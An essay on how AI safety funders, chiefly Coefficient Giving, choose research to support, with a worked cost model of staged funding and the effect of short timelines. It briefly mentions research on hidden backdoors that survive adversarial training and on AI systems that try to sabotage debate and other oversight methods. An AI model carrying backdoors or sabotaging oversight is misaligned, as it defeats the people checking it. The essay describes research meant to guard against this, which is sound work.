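The most frequently cited example of excessive caution is funders' treatment of Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA later made two of the Covid-19 vaccines possible. Franzoni and colleagues report that she submitted more than 20 grant applications, repeatedly failed to get funding, and lost her faculty position. Her breakthrough with Drew Weissman, published in 2005, relied partly on a grant he already held for something else. In 2007, NIH reviewers still complained that she had too little preliminary data.

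Karikó's story shows that reviewers can reject a very good idea, but not how often they do, because nobody tells the stories of applicants whom reviewers were right to reject. Her early proposals also had a real weakness, since nobody yet knew how to stop the immune system from reacting to mRNA.

Alignment funders may do well to be patient with researchers while still judging their methods strictly. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A funder that had judged the team only by its disappointing injury classifier might have missed its later work on AI control.

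### What alignment funders ask for

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, shows how unequal the main funders are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | No estimate |

Coefficient Giving's preferences therefore matter most. It described its preferences for technical research in most detail in *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The call offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. It has closed, but it shows how the funder weighed different kinds of work.

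The call set a high bar for "new moonshots", meaning entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems, and encouraged applicants to choose other topics if they could. But it sought new methods in crowded fields. In research on how models represent concepts, it aimed to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, and it noted that few interpretability methods had outperformed methods that don't look inside the model.

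None of the 21 areas is specifically for replication, but some of the suggested projects would check earlier work. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, mentions a finding that adversarial training fails to remove hidden backdoors from models and sometimes makes them worse. It asks whether this replicates and "how robust is it to small changes in the experimental set-up?" It also suggests testing debate and similar methods on the assumption that the AI systems involved are trying to sabotage them.

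In at least two cases, public accounts of failures also helped define what the funder would pay for next. The guide cites several studies in which supposedly deleted knowledge remained in a model, and bases its standard for new deletion methods on a test from one of them. It also recommends an argument by Daniel Ziegler, who worked on Redwood's injury classifier, that future projects should "change the task so that catastrophes require competence".

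Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's current call, is for founders of new organisations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders need "a compelling theory of change" (an explanation of how their work would reduce catastrophic risk) and must make progress with limited feedback. Founders of research organisations could supply some feedback themselves by naming a baseline and a result that would make them stop.

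Coefficient Giving's technical safety team also assesses possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to MATS's description of a research placement there, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Neglectedness is easy to confuse with being first. Nobody may have tried active learning on deceptive answers, but plenty of people work on detecting deception, so the problem isn't neglected.

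The Alignment Project, an international coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds smaller projects. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian teams will each get up to $165,000 a year. Granted AI, a website for grant applicants, says that the Alignment Project's first funding round favoured concrete, measurable advances over purely theoretical work. If that's right, a team with a weak first paper would have a chance of funding if it had a clear plan for a better experiment.

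Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research and made 27 safety grants in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000, about the right amount for a first attempt or a replication. However, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund is in transition and may pay grants late.

### Funding in stages

The American defence research agency DARPA gave Moderna $0.7 million to begin work on messenger RNA drugs and later awarded it up to $24.6 million. Franzoni and Veugelers think that funding in stages like this works best when projects can start small, allow quick tests or have clear milestones. They consider such projects unusual in the natural sciences, where equipment is often expensive. These projects are common in alignment, where a first experiment may need only a few days of computing.

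Suppose a funder pays for 20 first attempts at $100,000 each, and two of them are sound, meaning they would become productive lines of work with enough support. Continuing each one costs another $1 million. If the funder continues all 20, it spends $22 million and gets two sound lines, at $11 million each.

Now suppose the funder first runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the line is sound. On average, 1.6 of the two sound lines pass, and so do 3.6 of the 18 unsound ones. The funder continues these 5.2 lines and spends $7.2 million in all, or $4.5 million for each sound line that passes, but it loses one sound line in five.

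In general,

cost per sound line = (s + c(bp + (1 − b)f)) / bp

Here s is the cost of a start, c is the cost of continuing, b is the share of starts that are sound, and p and f are the chances that a sound and an unsound line pass the test. The answer depends heavily on b, which nobody has measured for alignment:

| Share of starts that are sound | Continue all | Test right 60% of the time | Test right 80% of the time | Test right 95% of the time |
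|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $55 million | $42 million | $19.5 million | $8.8 million |
| 10% | $11 million | $8.7 million | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 30% | $3.7 million | $3.1 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |

These figures leave out the cost of the test. If 10% of starts are sound and the test is right 80% of the time, the funder could spend up to $520,000 per test before the cost per sound line rose back to $11 million. Few comparisons with a strong baseline would cost nearly that much.

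Whether the lost sound lines matter more than the savings depends on whether the funder is short of money or of good applicants. With $22 million and plenty of applicants, it could use the savings to fund about 61 starts instead of 20, and would end up with 4.9 sound lines instead of two. If only 20 applicants are worth funding, the savings can't buy more starts. Spending the $14.8 million to get the extra 0.4 sound lines is then worthwhile if each sound line is worth more than $37 million.

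A second, independent test of the lines that failed would recover most of the sound ones among them, 0.32 on average, for an extra $3.2 million in continuation costs. That is $10 million per sound line, so the funder should support any good new applicants first.

What the test measures matters as much as its accuracy. A test that compared results only with the baseline would have ended the 2019 work on summaries. A funder could instead have asked whether the team could explain the failure and check its explanation cheaply. The team blamed its data, so paying for a small batch of better labels would have been a reasonable next step.

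Staging also takes staff time, which some funders lack more than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, claims that a very small number of advisers are delaying most of the tens of billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to spend. Small grants don't have to take much central staff time, though. By the bulletin's count, the funding platform Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with one full-time employee working on AI safety, partly by letting other people decide independently how to spend its money. Someone still has to run the tests, but it could be a paid researcher from another group.

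### Three uses for the next dollar

A funder with money left could pay for a new first attempt, a strong baseline for an existing line of research, or an independent replication. To compare these options, suppose a sound line is worth $10 million and every test is right 80% of the time. Spending $1 million to continue a line then makes sense only if the line has more than a 10% chance of being sound.

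| Use of the money | Chance that the line is sound | Decision that follows | Assumed cost | Expected gain before that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New first attempt with a baseline test | 10% | Whether to spend $1 million | $120,000 | $540,000 |
| Strong baseline after a weak positive result | 18% | Whether to spend $1 million | $20,000 | $330,000 |
| Replication after the line beats the baseline | 47% | Whether to spend $1 million | $100,000 | $0 |
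| Replication after the line beats the baseline | 47% | Whether to spend $5 million | $100,000 | $1.3 million |

Running the strong baseline gives the funder the most value per dollar, because it is cheap and would often stop the funder from wasting $1 million. Replication has no value before a $1 million decision, because even if it failed, the line of research would still have an 18% chance of being sound and the funder would continue it. A successful replication would change a $5 million decision, because it would raise the chance from 47% to 78%, and spending that much is justified only above 50%.

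The costs and values in the table are invented, and different ones could change the order. If only 2% of new attempts were sound, a new attempt would gain nothing, because passing the test would raise the chance that it was sound to only 7.5%. The table also leaves out what other people learn. If 20 teams elsewhere are using a method, a replication could be very valuable even if it didn't change the funder's own plans.

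Most lines of research also need only one or two strong baselines. A sensible funder would probably pay for those first, put most of the remaining money into new attempts, and commission a replication before making any very large grant. Publication bias is a reason to require replication teams, by contract, to publish their results whether or not the original finding holds up.

### When time is short

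All these sums assume that a funder can wait for test results. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks AI may transform the world within the next few years. The funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that organisations need time to hire and grow, so money now is worth more than money in two years. Coefficient Giving made one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

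Coefficient Giving also gives some new projects very large grants from the start. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate. The same money would pay for 1,600 first attempts at $100,000 each, but that is about seven times as many grants as Coefficient Giving made in this field in 2025.

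The worked example gives some support to this approach. Suppose the test takes a year, and this delay has a 30% chance of making a line's results arrive too late to be useful. With only 20 possible starts, testing then yields 1.1 useful lines instead of 1.6. Continuing everything becomes the better choice if a sound line is worth more than about $17 million, down from $37 million. Many people would value a sound line far more highly than that if control over superintelligent AI is at stake.

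But this argument works only when a funder has more money than good applicants. With a fixed $22 million and plenty of applicants, testing would still produce 3.4 useful lines of research, compared with two from continuing everything. Researchers' time is also limited, and a team that spends two of the last three useful years on an unsound method has only one left for other work.

Short timelines also give funders a reason to pass over many long shots. Even learning from human preferences took more than two years to get from poor summaries to a product, and debate took much longer to produce good evidence. A new combination that needs as long as debate did may be worth less than another year of work on something that already partly works.

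A project that is unlikely to succeed also needs a large possible benefit to justify funding it, and being untried doesn't provide one. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that many risky or novel proposals have no significant potential for a breakthrough. If active learning could at best catch a few more lies on quiz questions, funders facing an urgent deadline would have a reason to skip it.

Funders can avoid much of the delay by continuing to fund a line while they test it. If the $1 million pays for a year of work and the test takes three months, a funder that continues all 20 lines at once and stops those that fail would spend $10.9 million, or about $6.8 million per sound line, and the sound lines that pass would lose no time. But few people would leave a job for a grant that might end in three months. The funder could guarantee salaries for the full year and let teams whose method fails work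 on a better one for the other nine months, though this would use up much of the saving.
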